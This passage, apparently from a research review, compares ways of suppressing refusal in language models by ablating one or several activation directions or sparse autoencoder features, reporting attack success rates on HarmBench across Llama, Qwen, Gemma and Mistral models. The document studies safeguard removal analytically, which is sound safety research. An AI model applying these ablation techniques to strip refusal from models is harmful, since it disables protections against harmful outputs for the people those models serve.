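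The directions differed more in the reasons the steered models gave. With the direction for treating the model as a person, all of Gemma's 25 sampled answers cited the limits of an AI. With the general safety direction, all 25 cited safety. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent said the request was unclear. Llama's reasons matched the directions less closely, and its most common reason under the "person" direction was safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found a similar effect on a matched pair of prompts. Adding a direction specific to "I don't know" refusals made the model talk more about what it knew, while adding a safety-specific direction made it talk more about safety.

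Joad and colleagues also tested removal by ablating one direction at a time and counting how many harmful prompts, drawn from all 11 kinds, the model stopped refusing. In Gemma, ablating ten of the 11 directions stopped refusal on fewer than 5 per cent of prompts each, while ablating the crime direction stopped it on 14.1 per cent. Most of the directions could induce refusal when added, but the model did not depend on them to refuse. If a refusal direction must both induce refusal when added and reduce it when removed, the study found far fewer than 11 in Gemma.

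The team takes the broad effect of ablating the mixed direction as evidence of a large shared component, but the size of this effect is less certain than the main results suggest. In those results, ablating the mixed direction changed 87.1 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 69.5 per cent in Llama and 81.1 per cent in Gemma. In the paper's appendix, directions estimated from evenly mixed prompts changed an average of only 35.0, 37.9 and 45.8 per cent over five random draws. The higher figures match those for directions estimated from other selections of prompts.

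A shared component remains the best explanation, because some single directions removed most refusals across all 11 kinds. The discrepancy mainly shows how hard it is to estimate that component well. In Qwen, two directions from the same safety dataset changed 12.5 per cent and 87.1 per cent of refusals.

Joad and colleagues also looked for the shared component with a sparse autoencoder. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and compared the top 1,000 from each ranking. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. They suggest that the different directions combine many of the same features in different proportions, which would explain why the directions behave alike when added. However, lists this long may include many features that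 barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

### A dominant direction with smaller ones around it

Several directions may affect refusal without being equally important. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how the activations of Llama 3 8B shifted when the model was fine-tuned to refuse jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusal). They found that one dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions, at right angles to it, represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical narrative, and promoted or suppressed the dominant direction.

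Wollschläger and colleagues treat this result as further evidence of multiple independent refusal directions, while Young includes it among the reasons to doubt that one must remove several. Whether several directions exist is a separate question from whether one must remove them all. A role-play direction can affect whether a model refuses, but if it acts by strengthening or weakening the dominant direction, removing the dominant direction also blocks its effect. The finding comes from one model and one set of fine-tuning changes, so other models may be organised differently.

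Wang and colleagues, whom Young cites in support of the same view, measure how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to reliably induce and suppress it. Each added dimension should improve control until that number is reached, after which adding more should make little difference.

Researchers used three statistical methods to build spaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested them on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For safety refusals, one dimension was enough in both models. Adding more brought little improvement, and in Qwen, ablating three or five dimensions began to make the answers incoherent.

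The methods also produced distinct directions that controlled refusal about equally well, which is consistent with the finding on cones. All three methods worked in Qwen, and two worked in Llama. "One-dimensional" here means that one direction is enough to control refusal, even if many different directions would work.

By contrast, five dimensions did not give reliable control when the models were instructed to refuse everything. Llama still refused after ablation, while in Qwen ablation changed the refusals but badly damaged the answers. The directions for safety refusals were also of little use against these instructed refusals.

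Even for safety refusals, the evidence that further dimensions add nothing has two weaknesses. First, Wang and colleagues chose their extra dimensions to summarise differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Some of those differences may concern topic or wording, so the chosen space could leave out a direction that matters for refusal. Second, one direction already removed nearly every refusal, which left little for another to improve. The experiment shows that a second direction was unnecessary on these prompts, but one could still exist.

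### Removing overlapping directions

Estimated refusal directions usually overlap, as do most of the 11 in the study by Joad and colleagues. This complicates removing several of them, because removing one can restore part of another that was already removed.

Take the directions r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.8, 0.6), both of length one, and the activation x = (1, 1). The dot product of r₁ and r₂ is 0.8, so they overlap a good deal. Removing r₁ from x leaves (0, 1). The component of this vector along r₂ is 0.6, so removing r₂ means subtracting 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.36). The result is

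(0, 1) − (0.48, 0.36) = (−0.48, 0.64).

The component along r₂ is now zero, but the component along r₁, which the first step had removed, is now −0.48. The result also depends on the order of removal. Removing r₂ and then r₁ leaves (0, 0.16), which has no component along r₁ but a small one along r₂.

The remedy is to remove everything in the span of the two directions, meaning every vector that one can make by adding multiples of them. One way is to take out the part of r₂ that overlaps with r₁ before using it. Since r₂ − 0.8r₁ = (0, 0.6), the second direction becomes (0, 1) after rescaling to length one. Removing (1, 0) and then (0, 1) from x leaves (0, 0), and the order no longer matters. Wang and colleagues write the general version as

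x′ = (I − P)x, where P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V.

The rows of V are the directions to remove, I is the identity matrix, and P projects x onto the span of those directions. The ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse, which corrects for overlap between the directions and still works if one of them is redundant. With r₁ and r₂ as the rows, P equals I, so removing both directions from an activation with only two entries leaves zero.

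Removing overlapping directions one at a time is a different intervention from removing their span, because removing a later direction can restore part of an earlier one. If the model still refuses after sequential removal, a restored component may be the reason. Removing the span avoids this problem. The two procedures are identical for orthogonal directions, such as the basis of a concept cone.

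### From many directions to many removals

Young argues that a multi-dimensional representation of refusal does not show that suppressing refusal requires removing several directions. Wollschläger and colleagues tested each direction they sampled from a refusal cone by ablating it alone, so a cone is evidence that removing a single direction tends to be enough.

The number of removals needed depends on how later layers use the directions. Suppose that requests about fraud give the activation (4, 0), requests about malware give (0, 4), and harmless requests give (0.5, 0.5). The difference in means points along the diagonal, and ablating it turns the two harmful activations into (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Now compare two models that have these same activations:

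- One model refuses when the sum of the entries is above 2.25. After the ablation, both sums are zero, so it answers both requests. Removing one direction is enough.
- The other model refuses when either entry is above 1. Each harmful activation still has an entry of 2, so it refuses both requests. No single direction works for both, and an attacker has to remove the whole span.

The only way to tell these models apart is to remove the best single direction and check whether the model still refuses. Measuring angles between their activations does not reveal the difference, and neither does counting the directions that distinguish fraud from malware. Wang and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough to stop safety refusals in both of their models. The case for needing more than one direction is stronger across different kinds of refusal, some of which persist after the safety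 direction is removed.

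## Comparisons of removing several directions with removing one

In three studies, researchers removed one direction and then several from the same models. In each study, some models complied far more often with several directions removed than with one. Such a comparison is fair only if researchers search as hard for the single direction as for the set, which they did not do in the study with the largest gains.

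### Directions from a self-organising map

Difference in means replaces all the harmful prompts with one average point. If the prompts form several clusters, that point may lie in none of them. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, therefore used a self-organising map, an established method that summarises a cloud of data with a small grid of points called units. It takes one data point at a time and moves the nearest unit and its grid neighbours towards that point, until the units cover the dense parts of the cloud. They fitted a 16-unit map to activations on harmful prompts, subtracted the average harmless activation from each unit to get 16 candidate directions, and searched for sets of two to seven directions whose removal best suppressed refusal.

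A map with only one unit gives the ordinary refusal direction. Each step is then

w ← w + α(x − w),

where w is the unit, x is the activation on the current prompt and α is the step size. The two harmful activations in the earlier example were (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8). Start the unit at (0, 0), and let α be 1 for the first activation and ½ for the second. The unit moves to (2, 1) and then to (2, 1) + ½ × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 1.4), which is the average of the two. Piras and colleagues prove that a unit with a small fixed step size also ends up close to the average. This makes difference in means a special case of their method, though it doesn't show that more units work better.

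The 16 directions mostly point in similar ways. In Qwen2.5 3B, most pairs have a cosine similarity close to 1, and in Llama 3 8B the least similar pairs have a similarity of 0.17. Piras and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space, with each direction capturing one part of it. They argue that methods that require the directions to be orthogonal, such as the search for concept cones, may discard useful ones.

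They remove the chosen directions one after another, so the earlier warning about overlap applies. Because the order of removal matters, they treat different orders of the same directions as separate candidates in their search.

### Results on eight models

The team tested the interventions on HarmBench's 159 standard prompts, using each model's default system prompt, and judged the responses with HarmBench's own classifier. They also removed the most effective single direction they found using Wollschläger and colleagues' optimiser. The last model in the table, Mistral 7B RR, had extra training that disrupts its activations when content becomes harmful.

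| Model | Unmodified | Ordinary direction | Optimised single direction | Two directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
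| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B RR | 0.0% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

Removing several directions gave a higher attack success rate than removing the ordinary one in all eight models, by between 6 percentage points (Qwen2.5 3B) and 73 (Llama 3 8B). The smaller gaps amount to few prompts. On Qwen 7B, the attack succeeded on 140 of the 159 prompts with several directions and on 129 with one. The last column also uses the best of six test results for each model, so its figures are slightly too high. Removing more directions did not always help. On the defended Mistral, the success rate peaked with five directions and fell to 18.3 per cent with seven.

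On Gemma 2 9B, removing the best set of directions scores 57 points higher than removing the ordinary single direction, but less than 5 points higher than removing the optimised one. Most of the improvement on this model could therefore be achieved by removing a single, better-chosen direction.

Piras and colleagues report no test of general ability, so it is unknown how much removing up to seven directions harms it. The classifier would not count gibberish as a success, which makes severe damage unlikely, but a loss of skill at arithmetic or coding would not show up in these results.

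In Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions cut the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations from 8.82 to 2.18, and the spread of the harmful ones from 5.85 to 1.25. Across the eight models, the correlation between this spread and attack success ranged from −0.83 to −0.98. However, removing directions along which harmful prompts differ tends to reduce their spread anyway. Each correlation also uses only seven points, all from removing more and more directions from one model. The spread and attack success could therefore both depend on the number of directions removed, without either causing the other.

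### How much the search contributes

Piras and colleagues chose the single direction by computing one candidate from each layer, 28 to 42 in total depending on the model, and keeping the one whose removal most reduced the probability of typical refusal words. They chose the sets with an automated search of 128 trials for two or three directions and 512 for four or more. In each trial, the edited model answered a batch of validation prompts and a judge scored its answers. The search took eight hours on average. They name only one judge, so the search seems to have optimised the same score used in the test, though on different prompts.

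A longer search can produce a better result even if sets of directions are no more effective than single ones. To take invented figures, suppose that the true success rates of single directions and of sets are both normally distributed around 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that we can measure each rate exactly. The best of 32 candidates will then succeed about 61 per cent of the time on average, and the best of 512 about 70 per cent. The extra 9 points would persist on new prompts, but they come from testing more candidates rather than from removing more directions.

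One of the team's checks suggests that the pool of candidate directions matters. On Llama 2 7B, they searched for the best four directions twice, once among the 9 units of a smaller map and once among the 16 units of a larger one. Success on the validation prompts was 35.1 per cent with the smaller map and 54.7 per cent with the larger. Both searches chose four directions, so the gain of nearly 20 points came from having more candidates, or better ones, to choose from.

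Llama 2 7B also provides the best evidence that the number of directions removed matters. Removing three directions instead of two raised success on the test prompts from 7.5 to 25.8 per cent, with 128 search trials in both cases. Removing seven instead of four raised it from 45.9 to 59.1 per cent, with 512 trials in both. A more thorough search can't explain these improvements, because the larger sets were harder to search: 16 directions give 240 ordered pairs but about 58 million ordered sets of seven. The obvious explanation is the extra directions.

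In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, nearly all the gain over the ordinary direction came when the team went from removing one direction to removing two. Further directions added only 6 and 3 points, respectively. But the team also switched from the simple selection rule to the judge-guided search when they added the second direction. They did not run a search of the same length over single directions, which would have separated the effect of the second direction from the effect of the search.

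They also did not repeat the searches. Their reported error margins, all below one point, come from repeated judging and so do not measure how much a second search might change the result.

### Disagreement about the baseline

On some models, removing a single direction also worked far less well for Piras and colleagues than for other researchers. On Llama 2 7B, they measured a success rate of zero after removing the ordinary direction. Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6 per cent, which Piras and colleagues say in a footnote they could not reproduce. On Llama 3 8B, they measured 15.1 per cent for the ordinary direction and 32.1 per cent for the optimised one, while Wollschläger and colleagues had reported about 80 per cent for both. If 80 per cent is more accurate, the advantage of removing several directions from that model shrinks from 73 percentage points to about 8.

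The two conflicting Llama 2 results both come from tests that used the default system prompt, the same 159 test prompts and the HarmBench classifier. Going by the reported setups, none of these explains the difference, even though the system prompt mattered a lot in the 2024 study.

The two teams estimated the direction differently. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and considered several token positions at the end of the prompt. Piras and colleagues used 4,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless prompts from other datasets and considered only the last position. The larger sample should give a more precise average, but of a different collection of prompts. Piras and colleagues may also have missed the most effective direction by considering only one position.

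Differences in estimation cannot fully explain the gap between the two studies, because their results also differ for the unmodified models. Arditi and colleagues found that unmodified Qwen 7B and 14B gave harmful answers to 7.0 and 9.5 per cent of the prompts, compared with 43.4 and 45.6 per cent in the later study. Some other part of the set-up must differ, such as how the researchers formatted the prompts or generated the answers.

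Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, agree with the earlier results. They removed the ordinary direction from four models, and success rose sharply in each. They conclude that other refusal features may exist but do not work as a back-up, since removing one direction is enough to disable refusal. Their test used slightly different prompts, 200 drawn from HarmBench and AdvBench (another public set of harmful requests), but the same HarmBench classifier. Like Arditi and colleagues, they chose the direction from several layers and token positions. The narrower choice of positions is therefore a plausible reason for the weak baseline, though none of these studies tested this by changing one factor at a time.

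### One, three and five directions in Qwen models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) varied the number of directions more systematically. The study covers Qwen2.5 7B and four Qwen3 models, which reason at length before they answer. Its new method, RFM-AGOP, trains a classifier to tell harmful activations from harmless ones, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Winninger chose the method's settings by how accurately the classifier sorted new prompts, so the results for this method don't depend on a long search for the most successful attack.

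The study compares the self-organising map with the ordinary direction, the cone method of Wollschläger and colleagues, and a method that groups harmful prompts by topic and computes a difference in means for each group. The last method resembles the self-organising map. The table gives success rates on HarmBench prompts when Winninger removed one direction and when Winninger removed five.

| Model | Ordinary direction | Cone, one to five | Topic groups, one to five | Classifier-based, one to five |
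|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 67% to 72% | 62% to 74% | 77% to 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80% | 76% to 79% | 75% to 79% | 73% to 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 52% to 56% | 45% to 91% | 52% to 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 23% to 34% | 2% to 37% | 20% to 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6% | not tested | 0% to 12% | 6% to 19% |

The benefit of removing five directions instead of one depends on the method used to find them. On Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate rises by 5 points with the cone method, which is within the margin of error, and by 19 points with the classifier-based method. All of the 19-point gain comes from going from three directions to five, since the success rate with three was 75 per cent, slightly lower than with one. On Qwen3 8B, the success rate with five directions ranges from 34 to 73 per cent, depending on the method.

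Winninger concludes that one direction is not enough for models of 8 billion parameters or more. The results for Qwen3 8B support this for that model, because none of four methods got above 23 per cent with a single direction. But size is a doubtful explanation, because Arditi and colleagues reached 78 per cent on Qwen 72B with one direction, while five directions reached only 19 per cent on Qwen3 14B. The interventions may work less well on the larger Qwen3 models because of how their developers trained them, or because these models reason before answering.

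The training prompts are another possible cause. Winninger paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one similar in topic and structure, such as hacking a database and securing one. Petrov's result suggests that matching pairs by topic may weaken the ordinary direction. That direction still worked well on Qwen3 1.7B, so matched prompts don't always make it ineffective.

Winninger also removed one, three and five random directions to check whether removing arbitrary directions would weaken refusal. This had no effect in most models, and Qwen3 8B and 14B refused just as often after ten were removed. But in Qwen3 1.7B the attack success rate rose from 22 to 45 per cent, so some of that model's compliance may come from general disruption rather than the loss of a refusal signal.

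For the larger models, removing random directions is a weaker control than it seems. Five random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions contain on average only 0.1 per cent of an activation's squared length, so removing them barely changes anything. The classifier's directions probably contain much more. A stronger control would remove five directions that are just as prominent in the activations but unrelated to refusal.

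The additional directions also fail the second of the usual two tests, which is whether adding a direction makes the model refuse harmless prompts. Adding the first direction made Qwen3 8B refuse them. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon produced nonsense, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth never caused a refusal. Removing the later directions without the first was much less effective than removing all of them, including the first. Winninger doesn't know whether the later directions failed to induce refusal because of an implementation error or a misunderstanding of how the model represents refusal.

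Removing a direction can help suppress refusal even if that direction doesn't carry a refusal signal. For example, the direction might help the model recognise that a request is harmful or write a coherent refusal. The strict definition of a multi-direction intervention requires each direction to carry a refusal signal, and only the first of these five clearly qualifies.

Removing several directions left Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, unchanged but lowered the 14B model's score, for reasons Winninger could not explain. Winninger used two language models as judges, one more lenient than the other, and names measurement as the study's main problem.

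### A comparison under equal budgets

Young comes closest to a matched comparison. The study applies several methods to each of ten models, giving every method the same prompts for estimating directions and a nominal budget of 100 search trials. It then uses one selection rule, keeping the edit with the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts among those that barely changed the model's first word on harmless prompts.

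Two of the methods remove a single direction. One uses the ordinary difference in means. The other, here called the refined direction, first takes out whatever the direction shares with the average harmless prompt, and it also preserves the scale of the edited weights. A third method removes four directions found with a self-organising map. Young then used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to measure how many of 972 new harmful prompts each edited model still refused. Lower figures mean more effective removal.

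| Model | Unmodified | Ordinary direction | Refined direction | Four map directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% | 27.3% |
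| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Small (2024) | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

Removing the four map directions leaves less refusal than removing the ordinary direction on all ten models, by 5 to 36 points. This agrees with Piras and colleagues. But removing the refined direction leaves less refusal than removing the four map directions on seven of the ten, often by a wide margin. On average, the models still refused 52 per cent of prompts after removal of the ordinary direction, 33 per cent after removal of the four map directions, and 21 per cent after removal of the refined direction.

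Even the map method's better results than the ordinary direction may not come from removing more directions. The map method also preserves the scale of the edited weights, which the ordinary method doesn't, so the two differ in at least two respects. The refined method preserves that scale too, and its results show how much better removing a single direction can work with a more careful edit.

Most of these differences are also uncertain. Young repeated the searches on the two smallest Qwen models with a different random seed, and the remaining refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. From these repeats, Young estimates that two separately searched edits should differ by more than about 26 points before one can rule out chance. By that standard, the refined direction clearly beats the four map directions on Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 4 31B, and they don't clearly beat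 it on any model. The threshold comes from small models, though, and chance variation may be smaller when refusal is close to zero.

Equal budgets make the methods easier to compare, but the comparison may also underrate the map method. Piras and colleagues searched for the best combination of units, which probably accounts for some of the method's earlier success. Young just took the four units nearest to the most prompts, and warns that this narrower search may understate the original method. Young's edit also differs in other ways, such as making the directions perpendicular before removing them.

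Unlike Piras and colleagues, Young measured the effect on ability. Across all the main edits, including some by other methods, the average score on five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A single score can fall further than the average, and removing the four map directions from Gemma 4 31B lowered its score on a set of programming problems by 8.4 points.

Olmo 3.1 32B is the best candidate in this study for a model that needs more than one direction removed. It refused about two-thirds of the prompts after either single-direction edit, but only 41.7 per cent after the four map directions were removed. In this architecture, part of a removed direction can return to the residual stream, so Young also tried a corrected version of the refined edit. The correction lowered refusal by 7.5 points to about 57 per cent, still roughly 16 points above the four-direction result. A second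 search could plausibly close a gap of that size.

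## Experiments on sets of sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into thousands of features, which researchers can switch off separately. The two main studies of switching off sets of features give little sign that this weakens refusal more than removing a single refusal direction, although the right set might do so if the direction captures only part of what produces refusal. Both studies used the refusal direction to choose their features, and the one that compared the two interventions treated removing the direction as the upper limit.

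### A search that starts from the refusal direction

Prakash and colleagues looked for sets of features whose removal makes a model answer a request it had refused. They used 861 harmful prompts and studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for which other researchers had already released SAEs. For each prompt, they collected the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, discarded those with little influence on how the answer began, and used a statistical model to look for further features that interact with the remaining ones.

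After the discarding step, switching off the chosen features produced harmful answers to 70 per cent of the prompts in Llama and 33 per cent in Gemma. For the unmodified models, the paper lists 71 and 4, which are presumably numbers of prompts. Across all prompts, the sets drew on 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, so the set for any one prompt may be much smaller. As a control, the team switched off the same number of active features, chosen at random. This produced harmful answers to none of the prompts in Llama and five in Gemma, so switching off many features is not enough by itself.

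Because the search begins with the refusal direction, it is a targeted method that works with individual features. It can show which features make up that direction, but it is unlikely to find a refusal mechanism that uses a different one.

The team also tried a selection rule that ignores the refusal direction. The rule, adapted from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), picks features that are active on several tokens of the harmful prompt. Its best success rates were 10 per cent in Gemma and 7 per cent in Llama. The team left out the original rule's second step, which tests each candidate's effect on refusal. The result shows that the refusal direction is a useful guide, but a better alternative might also have done well.

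Prakash and colleagues give no success rate for removing the refusal direction from these models, so their study can't show whether feature sets are stronger or weaker than removing that direction. The sets also had a large advantage, because the search chose features for each prompt by checking whether the model complied with that same prompt. The 70 per cent figure is therefore the share of prompts for which the search found a working set, not a success rate on new prompts.

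Researchers test a refusal direction, by contrast, on prompts they did not use to choose it. When Arditi and colleagues removed one from Llama 3 8B, a classifier judged only 15 per cent of the answers safe. They used an earlier version of the model, different prompts and a different judge, so the two results are only roughly comparable, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the feature sets were more powerful.

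### Twenty features against one direction

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, made a more direct comparison in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the same two models and chose 20 features for each prompt, again starting with features close to the refusal direction, then keeping those with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the answer. They reversed the sign of these features' activity instead of switching them off.

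Reversing a feature can remove more of the refusal direction than switching it off does. In the earlier two-entry example, switching off the matching feature took its activity from 1.2 to zero and left a component of 0.8 along the refusal direction. Setting the activity to −0.8 reduces that component to zero. This stronger intervention is a less direct test of the feature's normal role, because it removes more than the feature contributed.

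Yeo and colleagues tested 100 prompts from each of three public collections and scored the responses with HarmBench's classifier. The results depended heavily on how they chose the 20 features. Choosing only by closeness to the refusal direction worked on Llama but failed on Gemma. Choosing only by estimated effect on the first word did poorly, and in Gemma it often picked features for unrelated subjects such as creativity. Combining the two criteria worked much better.

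The team calls removing the direction the "upper bound" and describes feature-based methods as attempts to approximate it. This is more an assumption than a finding, because the comparison was uneven. The team removed the direction in every layer but changed features only in some, which favours the direction. But each prompt had its own set of 20 features, which favours the feature sets. The team chose both the features and the direction using the test prompts, so the results don't show how well either would work on new prompts.

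A small course project posted online compared the two approaches in Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Removing the difference in means was about 1.9 times as effective as steering with one SAE feature, measured by how many harmful prompts produced harmful answers. A hybrid of the two produced 85 per cent more harmful answers than the difference in means alone, but slightly reduced performance on ordinary prompts.

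The project tested only one feature, so the hybrid's success does not show that combining features helps. The feature was associated with harmful content, and the author increased its activity instead of removing it. The hybrid therefore made the model less likely to refuse and also pushed it towards harmful subjects. The author did little tuning and named steering with several features as future work.

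The project's ranking of methods depended on the judge. Another method, which estimated the refusal direction after passing the activations through the SAE, looked more effective when the author counted answers without refusal phrases. It lost this advantage when HarmBench's classifier checked whether the answers were harmful.

### Features that become active when others are removed

Prakash and colleagues noticed that many features in their successful sets, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were not active on the prompts concerned. When the team left these features out of the sets, the number of prompts on which the removal worked fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though switching off an inactive feature should change nothing.

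They explain this by redundancy. Suppose feature A has an activity of 2 on a harmful prompt, and feature B, in a later layer, has an activity of 2 minus A's activity, with a minimum of 0. The model refuses if A and B add up to more than 1. Normally A is 2 and B is 0, so the model refuses. If we switch off A, B rises to 2 and the model still refuses. Switching off B alone has no effect because B is already 0. The model therefore complies only when both are off.

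If features were tested one at a time in an unmodified model, neither A nor B would appear to matter. Prakash and colleagues could find such features because they started with all the candidates switched off and tested the effect of switching small groups back on.

To test the explanation, the team switched off only the active features and watched the others. In Llama, 74 per cent of the redundant features became active on system tokens, and about 97 per cent of these did so on the marker that opens every text. This confirms that removing some features can activate others, but where they became active makes it doubtful that they act as a back-up for recognising harm. In this kind of model, a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. The opening marker comes before the request, so under the same edit its activations would be identical whether the request was for a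 weapon or a recipe.

These features must therefore be responding to the edit, not to the request. They may still affect refusal, since later tokens can attend to the opening marker. Yeo and colleagues excluded the marker's position from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and they found them uninformative.

The evidence from Gemma is stronger. Its redundant features were active on a range of tokens, with only 16 per cent of the activity on the opening marker. When the team artificially activated them during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and with stronger steering it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. In Llama, the same test produced broken text with scattered instances of "no". The test used only five harmless requests, but it suggests that at least some of Gemma's redundant features can induce refusal.

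The last stage of the search added features that the statistical model had linked to the others. Success rates were 57 per cent in Llama and 31 per cent in Gemma, slightly lower than before, although the sets drew on more features (556 and 2,702). The team attributes the drop to leaving out redundant features. A larger set is therefore not necessarily better, and its size matters less than which features it contains.

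In Llama, switching off only the newly added features was enough in 330 of 372 cases. These features seem to work largely through the original ones rather than as a second, independent route to refusal. Switching them off also switched off 12 per cent of the original active features, on average, and reduced the activity of the rest by 81 per cent. In Gemma, switching off the added features alone worked in only eight cases and left the original features almost unchanged.

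The paper also argues that refusal features interact non-linearly, because features ranked by a linear probe worked on only 101 prompts in Llama. This evidence is weaker, because the difference in results may come from information that the probe didn't have. The statistical model ranked features by their similarity to ones that the team already knew to be effective, while the probe ranked them by how well they distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

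### From recognising harm to refusing

Yeo and colleagues found a similar chain by comparing seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for every category. Others appeared in only some of the sets and often concerned a particular subject, such as violence or drugs. Changing the shared features made the models comply much more often than changing the specific ones, even within the category that the specific ones came from. In Llama, changing only the specific features had little effect.

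The specific features still influence refusal indirectly. Steering against them reduced the activity of the shared features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Steering against random sets 100 times as large reduced it by only 5 and 19 per cent, respectively. The researchers conclude that the specific features represent harm and activate the shared ones, which produce refusal. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

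If features activate one another in a chain that leads to refusal, adding more of them to a set can bring little benefit, because blocking the earlier features has less effect once the few closest to refusal are blocked. The number of features that influence refusal is then a poor guide to how many one must change.

Yeo and colleagues also used these features to study text-only attacks, comparing reworded harmful requests with plain versions that the models refused. The shared refusal features were 73 per cent less active in Gemma and 40 per cent less active in Llama when the rewording succeeded, but only 18 and 10 per cent less active when it failed. In Llama, the harm features were only 10 per cent less active even when the attack succeeded, so the model may still have represented the request as harmful. Measuring a single refusal direction can show that an attack lowers refusal, but it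 may not show whether the attack also weakens the model's representation of harm.

### What a feature set leaves behind

Besides back-ups, a set can fail because it omits features that matter. Yeo and colleagues searched only features near the refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may exclude relevant ones, especially for requests that are hard to make a model answer, and that a small set may also miss some. The last stage of the search by Prakash and colleagues could add features that point in other directions, but it chose them for their links to features already found near the refusal direction. Comparing selection rules partly tests for omissions, since the same number of badly chosen features has much less effect, but it can't reveal refusal features that every rule missed.

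Another problem is the SAE's reconstruction error, which both studies added back after changing the features. If the error contains some of the refusal signal, switching off features can't remove that part.

Yeo and colleagues measured this loss in Gemma. The released SAE was trained on a base model, before chat training, and its reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. The reconstruction therefore missed about a quarter of the original's squared length (1 − 0.86² = 0.26). After the team trained the SAE further on chat data, the similarity rose to 0.98 and the missing share fell to about 4 per cent. They suggest that such SAEs could yield better feature sets, but did not test whether the improvement made refusal easier to remove.

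The remaining problem is damage to the model. A feature's direction may serve several purposes, so each extra change risks disturbing something unrelated. The table compares the models' prediction error (lower is better) on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. The searched sets come from Prakash and colleagues, and the sets of 20 from Yeo and colleagues. Figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

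| Model and feature set | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Feature set changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, searched sets | 3.40 | 3.46 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, searched sets | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 features | 2.85 | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 20 features | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.96 |

Prakash and colleagues understate the difference for Llama when they describe the error after removing features as "slightly higher" than after removing the direction. Removing the features raised the error by 0.89 on a logarithmic scale, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token only about 41 per cent of its previous probability. Removing the refusal direction had no measurable effect. Some of the lost refusals may therefore be a side effect of general disruption, although HarmBench's classifier should have rejected incoherent answers and the random features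 did not produce the same result.

In Gemma, the sets of 20 features did less harm than removing the direction. They raised the error less, and they lowered the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 0.8 points instead of 4.3. The reverse was true in Llama, where the sets lowered the ARC score by 4.1 points and removing the direction lowered it by 0.6, so neither intervention is consistently more precise.

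The two studies changed the features differently, so their results don't show how damage grows with the number of features. They do show that damage doesn't depend on the number alone. When Yeo and colleagues chose 20 features simply because their activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, Gemma's score on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, fell from 62.2 to 23.2. With the 20 features from their combined method, it fell only to 60.1.

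Prakash and colleagues varied the number of features more directly in the last stage of their search. Llama's answers degenerated once the sets were large enough, but Gemma still gave harmful answers at the largest size they tried.

### Strengthening refusal with one feature

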